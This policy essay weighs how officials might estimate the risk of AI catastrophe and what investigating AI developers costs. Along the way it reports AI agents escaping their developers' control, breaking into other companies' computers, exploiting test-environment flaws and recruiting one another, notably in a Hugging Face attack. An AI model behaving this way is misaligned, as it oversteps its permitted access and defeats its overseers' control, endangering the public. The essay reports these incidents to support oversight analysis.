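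The 62% is not the probability of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An ordinary error that blacked out a city might kill hundreds of people without involving any of the three behaviours in the statute. The survey also closed a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the forecasts don't take the attack into account.

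Individual estimates vary widely around the median. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters gave figures near zero. Few participants changed their minds, even though they spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites another study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried forecasters put it at 25%.

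An official deciding whether to investigate one company also needs a much narrower estimate than any survey provides. The experts gave a 5% chance that, under rapid progress, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is about 0.2% a year for the whole world. If five developers shared the risk equally, each would account for about 0.04% a year, and an investigation could remove only part of that. This conversion is rough because the risk would vary by year and by developer, but it shows how misleading it would be to quote the 5% in a case against a single firm.

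The usual way to decide which forecasters to trust, checking their records, doesn't work for very rare events. A forecaster could exaggerate every remote danger by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment in which one forecaster always reports the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. Showing with confidence that the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

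Surveys may also attract people who are already worried. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that belief in AI's power draws people into AI research, and that concern about extinction draws people into forecasting. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey because the researchers who chose to reply may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts points out that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four different wordings and got similar answers. That is a good reply to the complaint that the wording produced the result, but it doesn't address who chose to reply.

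The forecast for the smaller disaster is easier to check. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if the disaster happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would have happened by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. Whether it happens by then would not prove the panel right or wrong, but checking forecasts about cybercrime losses and AI capabilities over the same period could show which panellists understand the subject.

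### Extrapolating from incidents that stopped short

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated the risk of a serious reactor accident by studying smaller failures, such as a broken pump or generator, which are far more common than damage to a reactor core. Its analysts start with what failed and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If a plant loses one of three independent safeguards, and each of the other two fails one time in a hundred, the chance that the event would have become an accident is 1 in 10,000. Adding up these figures over many events gives a rough measure of how close the industry has come to disaster.

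The method works because engineers have a detailed model of the plant and records of how often its parts fail. Nobody has an equivalent model of the path from an escaped AI agent to a mass-casualty event. Investigators can still ask, as the regulators do, what kept an incident from becoming much worse. At Hugging Face, it may have been a shutdown that happened for unrelated reasons.

Asteroid researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this calculation because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Analysts have done something similar with deaths from terrorist attacks. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that this method would fail for AI because there have been too few deaths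 to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe current systems, while people are mostly worried about future ones.

A simpler approach is to count incidents and note that none became a catastrophe. OpenAI's reported total of more than 80 losses of control invites this calculation. Suppose there were exactly 80 incidents, all similar and independent, and each had the same unknown probability p of becoming a catastrophe. The chance that none did is (1 − p)^80. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

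p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037, or about 3.7%.

If the true chance of catastrophe were higher than 3.7% per incident, a record of 80 harmless incidents would have been quite surprising. A lower chance, including zero, fits the record well. The 3.7% is therefore an upper limit, and an official would be wrong to present it as an estimate of the danger. The limit is still high, because at 3.7% per incident, another 80 incidents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a record of about 3,000 harmless incidents.

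Even 3.7% is too low, because real incidents are not independent. Agents from the same family of models share habits learned in training, they may exploit the same flaw in the same test environment, and at Hugging Face they recruited one another. If the 80 incidents came from only ten separate causes, and incidents with the same cause always had the same outcome, the company would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to about 26%.

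*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to expect disasters to depend on one another. One attack can set off others once someone discovers a new exploit or a model reaches a new level of ability. Damage can also spread between sectors, for example from a power grid to financial markets. A long quiet period may then be weak evidence about the next month, and several disasters may happen together.

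The incidents also aren't similar. Harmless failures by last year's agents are weak evidence about a more capable model that can do more damage when it escapes. But a company that fixes the cause of each failure may make the next one less dangerous. An official using the count should group the incidents by cause, set aside those that couldn't have led to serious harm, and ask what has changed since. For most developers, this would probably leave too few comparable cases for a useful calculation. The official could still use the records to check whether the same cause kept returning after the company said it had fixed it.

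### Writing scenarios and asking underwriters to price them

Counting incidents can't reveal a kind of disaster that has no small version, or one that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those observed, those imagined but not observed, and those never imagined. An analyst who uses only the historical record assumes in effect that the worst past event is the worst possible one. "Dark speculation" is meant to move events from the unimagined class to the imagined one before they happen.

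In one procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate community of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and writes another story. The separation matters because someone who has just invented a frightening story is a poor judge of its probability. Underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a very low probability.

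The US Treasury already does something like this for terrorism. In one exercise it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. No such attack had happened. Carpenter and colleagues write a comparable AI scenario in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They want each scenario to include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, so that the exercise also produces ideas for prevention.

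They describe the total loss with a compound Poisson model, which insurers also use for cyberattacks:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate, and the losses are independent of one another and of the number of catastrophes. The expected loss per year is then the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe.

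Suppose a certain kind of attack on a power grid happens once every 50 years on average and costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. A disaster that happens once every 5,000 years and costs $1 trillion has the same expected loss, but its annual losses vary more, with a standard deviation of about $14 billion instead of $1.4 billion. A government that looked only at the average would treat the two alike, although it could borrow to pay for the first and might struggle to recover from the second.

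The model also shows how much an analyst can miss by refusing to speculate. If the imagined disasters carry an expected loss of $200 million a year and the analyst notices only a quarter of it, his estimate is $150 million too low. But this result depends on using the underwriters' figures as the benchmark. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but in that part of the model they assume the errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate AI disasters, the analyst who ignores the stories could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this possibility and hope that sceptical underwriters will prevent such exaggeration, which is plausible but untested for AI.

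The terrorism precedent is also weaker than it looks. The Treasury mainly asked insurers what the Atlanta bomb would cost, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they covered. For AI, the harder question is how likely the disaster is, and underwriters have no special knowledge of whether a model will escape its developer's control. Underwriting can probably improve estimates of the damage much more than estimates of the probability.

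Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely but can also make it more believable. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m., for example, is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the city. To estimate the total probability, the agency would have to add up many scenarios without counting the same disaster twice, and it would still miss any that nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers tend to imagine variations on familiar events, and that a misaligned AI might choose a form of attack its overseers had not prepared for. They also warn against imposing the harshest restrictions just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

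### What an insurance price reveals

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has more reason to be careful than a survey respondent. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year for a policy that pays $1 billion after a disaster. If it expects at least to break even, it must think the chance of a full payout is at most 1% a year. Its real estimate is probably lower, because the premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty.

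The price of an insurance policy gives no information about losses above the policy's limit. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion has no reason to work out whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. A developer also has little reason to buy cover for more than it could lose in bankruptcy. And no insurer can price human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Officials should also be careful not to read much into an insurer's refusal to cover AI disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so excluding AI disasters is partly normal practice. He thinks a specialised insurer for the leading developers is unlikely to emerge unless the government requires them to buy cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in such a requirement, although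 he also describes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers.

Differences in how an insurer treats developers would be more informative. If an insurer inspected the records of two similar companies, then refused to cover one or charged it five times as much as the other, an official would have good reason to ask what the insurer had found. The insurer's questions and the developer's answers might be more useful than the price.

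### The chance that the argument is wrong

Developers sometimes defend a risky activity by arguing that disaster is practically impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an official shouldn't take a very low figure at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The official wants the probability of disaster overall, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

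P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report estimates a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The report's estimate adds only about one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

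Experts probably make serious mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives may depend on getting them right. An error can also lie in the underlying theory, or in the model built from it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

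The closest precedent for AI is the dispute over particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year, largely because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists calculated.

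The argument had a flaw. Nobody could survive to observe their own planet's destruction, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Their estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year, but the laboratory had been relying on a weaker argument than its experts believed.

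According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below one in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. He may well have been right that the danger was negligible, but no argument could support a probability that low, because people make mistakes far more often than that.

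The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their example, which gives a total risk of about one in a million instead of one in 100,000. An official could sensibly use the probability they would have given before reading the argument. That number is tiny for a harmless activity such as dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. It is clearly higher for agents that have already broken into other companies' computers.

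A developer can reduce the problem by offering a second, independent argument. For example, it might argue that an agent can't leave its test environment, and also that the agent couldn't do serious damage if it did. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This calculation assumes the arguments are independent, so it doesn't apply to two safety checks that rely on the same monitoring software.

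Model error matters much less when an estimate is already high, and it can then lower the overall probability. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall probability is about 45%. Officials should therefore test alarming arguments the same way they test reassuring ones.

AI developers rarely give a figure precise enough to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety plans of twelve developers and scored each below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. An investigator may need to ask a developer for its estimate and the argument behind it before anyone can look for flaws in that argument.

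### Whether such numbers should influence policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. He can point to similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. He can calculate the answer from a reliable theory, but no such theory exists. Or he can ask the sceptic to trust his judgement, which is hard when nobody can measure his skill at predicting such events.

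They are also unimpressed by attempts to allow for model error, because no model can give the probability that it is wrong, so the adjusted figure is partly a guess too. This is a fair criticism of the formula above, although the historical rate of errors at least gives the guess some basis.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to these estimates is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and "experts feel that the risk is 10%" is a weak one. Numbers can also make vague fears look like measurements. As FTC chair, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

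Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good argument for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, but a much weaker one for extinction, since correctly predicting next year's test scores doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.001% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones.

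A stronger reply is that officials can't avoid judging the probability. If they do nothing because the numbers are unreliable, they are acting as if the risk were small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument and points out that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert estimates. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

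Unreliable estimates are easier to defend as ranges than as single numbers. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the lower bound on the probability of rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the upper bound, Plausibility, is 4/6. A single probability of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, would hide how little you know about the others.

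Two experts who both say "25%" may therefore mean different things. One may have strong evidence, 25% of which points to catastrophe and 75% to safety. The other may know almost nothing, and put 0.1% of her certainty on catastrophe, 0.3% on safety and 99.6% on neither. She also gets 25%, because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.1 plus 0.3. But her range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%. Lohn suggests that officials ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. More records could change the second expert's mind much more easily than the first's, so her answer gives officials more reason to gather evidence.

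A range of 0.1% to 99.7%, however, rules out almost nothing. Averaging estimates can also mislead when they differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose five equally credible experts say 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The average is about 2.2%, but the median is 0.1%, and four of the five experts put the risk below the average. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates makes a similar point about his own estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and prefers to show the whole distribution. If the five experts are equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for calculating an expected loss, but it depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. An official who uses it should disclose this dependence and examine that expert's reasons with particular care.

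An official can often decide without choosing a number within the range. A risk researcher commenting on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests starting with the decision and working out which probabilities would change it. Suppose an official's credible range is 0.01% to 10%. If a request for records is worthwhile at any probability above 0.001%, it is worthwhile across the whole range, and the official can make it without resolving the experts' disagreement. But if a halt to testing is worthwhile only above 1%, the official has to judge whether the probability is above that threshold.

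Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, but an investigation of a known break-in could be useful even to someone who thinks extinction is impossible. Commenters in the same thread beneath their essay point out that developers already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what would happen without government action. A better estimate of the overall risk would not solve this problem, because an official needs to know how much the investigation would reduce the risk, and none of the surveys in the table covered that.

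## What an investigation costs, and who pays

A leading AI developer can probably answer an investigative demand for less than it earns in a day. Small companies, outside researchers and the agencies have far less money to spare. The harms that worry critics most, such as abandoned research and falling behind China, are the hardest to measure, and many would come from a restriction rather than an investigation.

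### Lawyers, documents and engineers

The FTC did not have to estimate the cost of the demands it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires federal agencies to estimate the burden of collecting information from the public, but it exempts investigations of particular companies. The closest available figures come from other kinds of compulsory disclosure.

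In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or owned a very large computing cluster. Each company would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions about its security, safety tests and plans. In the proposal published on GovInfo, the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies qualified and that the work would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. At $500 an hour, the total cost would be $2.5 million a year.

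The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, so nobody could compare the estimate with real reports. Technology trade associations thought the schedule was too demanding. CCIA (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions, and SIIA (2024) warned of "significant operational burdens". Even if the department's estimate was right, it is a poor guide to the cost of an investigation. A company can prepare for the same questions every quarter, but investigators looking into an accident want internal messages, which lawyers have to find and read before handing them over.

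Merger reviews are a better comparison. When the FTC or the Justice Department has doubts about a merger, it can issue a "second request" for the companies' internal documents. EDRM's *Beating the Bad Odds of an Antitrust Investigation* puts the average cost, including lawyers, economists and document-review firms, at $4.3 million and the highest at about $9 million. EDRM is a trade group for the document-review business, so it has some interest in making the work look daunting.

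Estimates of how many people's files a company must search also differ. The FTC found that buyers searched the files of 30 people on average, and the companies they were buying searched the files of 22. An earlier American Bar Association survey of 23 second requests had reported searches of 94 people's files or more. The true figure may lie in between, since the FTC would like its demands to look light and the lawyers would like them to look heavy. Lawyers also bargain over what to search, which *Findings from the Second Request Compliance Burden Survey* (Boberg and Dick, 2014) calls a familiar exercise. The two AI companies will therefore probably produce less than the FTC requested in the 50 pages it sent to each.

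Notifying the government of a merger costs much less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *HSR New Rule Practitioner Survey Synopsis* puts the average at $155,000, up from $79,569 before the FTC introduced a longer form. *Chamber Survey Says Overhaul Doubled Merger Filing Burden* (Koenig, 2025) notes that the survey was small and that the Chamber was challenging the new form in court.

An AI inquiry needs fewer economists than a merger review but more engineers, because someone has to explain what the agents' logs mean. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of $35 billion over the previous twelve months, or $6.6 million per employee. If a demand occupied 50 engineers for a month, and each cost the company $1 million a year, their time would be worth about $4.2 million. Valued at revenue per employee, it would be worth $27.5 million, but that is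 probably too high, since customers go on paying while an engineer answers questions. Investigators may also want to question the few people who are repairing the security flaw, and delaying that work could cost more than their salaries.

Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.6 million an hour.

| Task | Cost | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Resemblance to an AI inquiry |
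|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | $155,000 | 1 minute | Weak: a standard form |
| Commerce Department's reports, all companies for a year | 5,000 hours, or $2.5 million at $500 an hour | 20 minutes | Weak: predictable questions |
| Second request, average | $4.3 million | 34 minutes | Fair: a compulsory search of internal files |
| Second request, high | $9 million | 71 minutes | Fair |
| 50 engineers for a month, valued at revenue | $27.5 million | 3.6 hours | An invented example |

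These sums look smaller against revenue than against profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%, so it needed about eleven hours to earn $9 million in profit. That is still a small expense for a company with $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it would have been a greater burden a year earlier. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

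The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three researchers a total of only 18 working days. They left important questions open, but a few experts with good access can apparently learn a lot for much less than a merger review costs.

### Who pays the bill

A developer's shareholders are the first to bear its legal costs. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But a special share, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most ordinary matters. If they run a careless test that leads to an inquiry, the other shareholders bear about nine-tenths of the cost. Taxpayers may bear some of it too, since an American company can usually deduct legal fees from its taxable profit.

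Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments can keep such costs off small companies by regulating only the largest training runs. Few companies can afford those runs, and he expects compliance to cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. He offers no measurements, but Anthropic's figures support him. A $9 million bill would be a larger burden for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, at 1.8% of its annual revenue, and could put a start-up with $10 million in revenue out of business.

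A threshold doesn't protect everyone whose records investigators want. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency will later subpoena outside organisations. METR doesn't sell AI models, so it has no revenue from them to pay its lawyers. If examining an accident leads to a subpoena, other small groups may decline to examine the next one, and officials would lose one of their few independent sources.

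The agency must also pay people to read what it collects. Ten specialists would cost $2.5 million a year, at $250,000 each including overheads. A government can afford that, but it may struggle to find ten people who understand both AI agents and evidence. CCIA warned that Commerce would have to review large amounts of information quickly every quarter, and SIIA wanted the amount to be manageable for the department as well as for companies. Both groups were arguing for lighter duties on their members, but they were right that an agency gains nothing from records it can't understand, even though the company has paid to produce them.

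### Delay and the share price

Delay is often the most expensive part of a merger review. Complying with a second request typically takes two to four months and can extend a deal by ten months or more, according to Thomson Reuters guidance cited in ComplexDiscovery's *The Second Request Pulse*. In the first half of 2026, the Justice Department finished its merger investigations about two months faster on average than the FTC, according to the law firm Akin (2026).

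An official can learn little about AI inquiries from these delays. Merging companies can't complete their deal until they have answered investigators, but a developer can go on training and selling models while its lawyers collect documents. An inquiry delays research only by taking up researchers' time or making managers hesitate.

An investigation might also disrupt a company's plans to sell shares. Anthropic was preparing to list when it received the FTC's October demands, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Five weeks after the first demand, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They rose another 17% on the first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), although the technology-heavy Nasdaq had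 fallen more than 11% since early October. The investors quoted by The Korea Times worried about the cost of data centres and whether the returns would justify it.

The inquiry didn't prevent the sale, but it may have lowered the price. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without it. The offering valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, so even a 1% reduction would have been $15 billion, over 1,600 times the cost of an expensive second request.

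A fall in the share price isn't always a cost of the investigation. If investigators reveal that a company's test environments are insecure, the shares may fall because investors had been paying too much for a company that already had this problem. The investigation does real damage if the shares fall because investors expect officials to punish the company unfairly. A fall can include both kinds of loss, so counting all of it as a cost of the investigation may overstate that cost.

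### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

An investigation creates new copies of sensitive information. A rival could use a developer's training methods to catch up, and a criminal could exploit a list of unrepaired software flaws. The Commerce Department would have asked companies for the results of tests on whether their models could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find software vulnerabilities or copy themselves. The department called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on storing it.

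Federal law would have kept the answers confidential. That discourages officials from leaking them but does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. A collection of test results from every leading developer would also be a more attractive target than any one developer's files.

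Nobody has good figures for this risk, but its expected cost could easily exceed the legal bill. If the chance of a damaging theft is one in a thousand and the theft would cause $10 billion in harm, the expected cost is $10 million, slightly more than an expensive second request. This drawback is probably the most awkward one for an official who fears a catastrophe, because the stolen records could help cause one. The risk depends heavily on what investigators copy. Emails about whether managers ignored an alert are much less dangerous than instructions that a model wrote for growing a virus.

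### Research that nobody does

A company under scrutiny may also give up useful work, and the people who would have benefited may never find out. If fear of an inquiry led Anthropic to drop a project worth one day of its revenue, the loss would be about $183 million, or 20 times the cost of an expensive second request. The abandoned work could be safety research. California's lawyers used OpenAI's findings about misbehaving agents against it, so a cautious executive might decide not to run more experiments.

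The Trump administration made this worry official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's claim that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The administration told the FTC to review every investigation begun under President Biden and make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The instruction, which IAPP's *A View from DC* quotes in full, doesn't define "unduly" or estimate the burden. Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) predicted that Microsoft would gain from the change, so some of the relief would go to a company that could easily afford lawyers.

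The instruction didn't cover the FTC's 2026 inquiry, which began under Trump. It was also more about the legal theories behind an investigation than the cost of answering one. An official could follow it and still demand records of a break-in, as long as the suspected violation was a conventional one such as deception.

There is little evidence that inquiries suppress research. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that reporting duties could hold back open-source AI, since a project with many contributors may have no clear owner to file the reports. This was a reasonable concern about how the rule would work, but Commerce believed that nearly every model then in use fell below its threshold and that any company above it would be well funded. OpenAI kept publishing embarrassing findings in October and November 2026, while California was investigating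 it. One company's behaviour over two months proves little, and researchers who quietly drop an idea leave no record of it. But critics who claim that an inquiry will destroy valuable research should at least be able to name the kind of project at risk and explain why a request for documents would end it.

### Political misuse

Officials can use a safety inquiry to punish a company they dislike even if they never win a case, because the company has to pay its lawyers either way. Anthropic has told investors it fears that its views on regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and worse treatment of its employees' visa applications.

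The fear has some basis. President Trump mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel", and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. In 2025, a federal judge found that the FTC had probably retaliated against Media Matters for its journalism. If the company that calls most loudly for safety rules also receives the most subpoenas, other developers will notice, and some may keep quiet.

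In this case the break-ins by Anthropic's models gave the agency an ordinary reason to ask questions, and it questioned OpenAI too. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out and supporting political groups, so the inquiry hasn't silenced it. A smaller company with less money might have given in. The risk of misuse is greatest when officials can open an inquiry on suspicion alone, but that power also makes inquiries useful before a disaster. Misuse also harms the public by making people less inclined to believe the next inquiry when the danger is real.

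### Losing ground to China

Many American officials and executives worry that scrutiny at home will help Chinese developers. SIIA asked the Commerce Department to make sure that American innovation didn't fall behind, and Trump calls AI vital to the national interest. The argument is most persuasive if the leading companies are only months apart and the first to build a much more capable system gains a lasting advantage. A short delay could then do permanent harm. It could even increase the risk of catastrophe if the developer that took the lead was less careful.

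An ordinary inquiry is unlikely to cause such a delay. If fifty engineers spent a month on it, that would take up about 0.08% of Anthropic's staff time for the year, and the company could keep training models. The damage would be greater if the fifty included the few people nobody else could replace. But a competitor six months behind could catch up completely during a six-month halt to training. The argument about China is therefore weak against most subpoenas and much stronger against long restrictions.

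China also regulates its AI developers. Belfield lists the country's rules on generative AI and a draft law that, like American proposals, would give extra scrutiny to models trained with a lot of computing power. Regulatory burdens would put American companies at a relative disadvantage only if their rivals didn't face them too.

The information an investigation collects can also help a country compete. Commerce justified its proposal partly by arguing that the armed forces couldn't rely on insecure or unpredictable models, and that the government needed test results to find out which models were fit to use. But a theft of the government's files could give a foreign developer years of expensive research for free. If the inquiry is narrow, the United States may be more likely to lose ground to China through such a theft than through engineers' lost time.

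### Attention taken from people already harmed

An attorney general who assigns staff to a hypothetical disaster has fewer people to help children whom chatbots are harming now. If an office has ten employees who can interpret an AI company's technical records, and four of them spend a year on escaped AI agents, only six are left for cases about self-harm, scams and sexual images. These cases have identifiable victims, and a successful one may help people within a year or two. Parents of an injured child could reasonably ask why an office with so few experts was studying an event that might never happen.

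Governments pursued both catastrophic risk and harm to children in 2026, though we can't tell how many more cases about children they would have brought otherwise. In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to minors and other users. The FTC's demands covered privacy as well as security incidents. When the same documents bear on two subjects, one inquiry can cover both while taking little attention away from either. An inquiry into whether a future model might help someone build a weapon would overlap much less with a child-safety case.

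Officials can also neglect present harms without focusing on speculative ones. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment in its hurry to develop AI. The administration had called for less enforcement and had not asked agencies to study extinction instead. An agency that drops a speculative inquiry will help present victims only if it reassigns the staff to their cases.

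Public opinion gives officials some reason to keep working on control of AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. As reported, the pollsters didn't ask people to choose between that goal and protecting children, though an office with ten specialists may have to.

### Charging an inquiry with the cost of a ban

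Opponents of investigations often count the cost of a restriction that might follow. In June 2026, four days after the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the problem as the government's power to "shut it down". Such a shutdown could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales, but no subpoena had led to the ban. In its share offering, the company listed the FTC inquiry among its political risks, alongside the possible return of export controls. Investors need to know about both, but an official deciding whether to request records shouldn't treat them as equally harmful. The Action Plan also applies the same test to investigations and final orders, asking whether they "unduly burden" innovation, although only an order can end a product.

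People who favour intervention sometimes make the opposite mistake, using the low cost of disclosure to make a restriction sound cheap. Belfield is probably right that sharing an existing risk assessment with the government would add little to a developer's work. But he also suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve each large training run, and that a run shouldn't go ahead unless they are satisfied it is safe. The paperwork for a refused run might cost a few million dollars, while the refusal could waste a year of preparation and leave customers without a useful product. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August used one letter to ask it to preserve records and to stop a whole category of tests. Preserving records costs almost nothing, but stopping the tests could be very expensive, and it would be misleading to defend the second request by pointing to the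 cost of the first.

The cost of an inquiry is still connected to the cost of a restriction, because an inquiry can make a restriction more likely. If it raises the chance of a $10 billion restriction by one percentage point, the expected cost is $100 million, more than ten times a large legal bill. An official who counts that sum should also count the harm the restriction would prevent. The sum is a net cost of the inquiry only to the extent that a later decision-maker, with more evidence than the official has now, would impose the restriction by mistake.

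## Weighing a small chance of disaster against certain costs

An investigation that costs $50 million is worth the money if, on average, it prevents more than $50 million in harm. A small chance of a vast disaster can be enough to pass this test. But the result depends heavily on what officials would do with the findings and on the size of the worst disasters, which they know very little about.

### The break-even rule

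To estimate the expected benefit of an investigation, an official multiplies the probability of catastrophe (p), the share of that risk the investigation would remove (e), and the loss if the catastrophe happened (L). The investigation is worthwhile if the result exceeds its cost (C):

p × e × L > C

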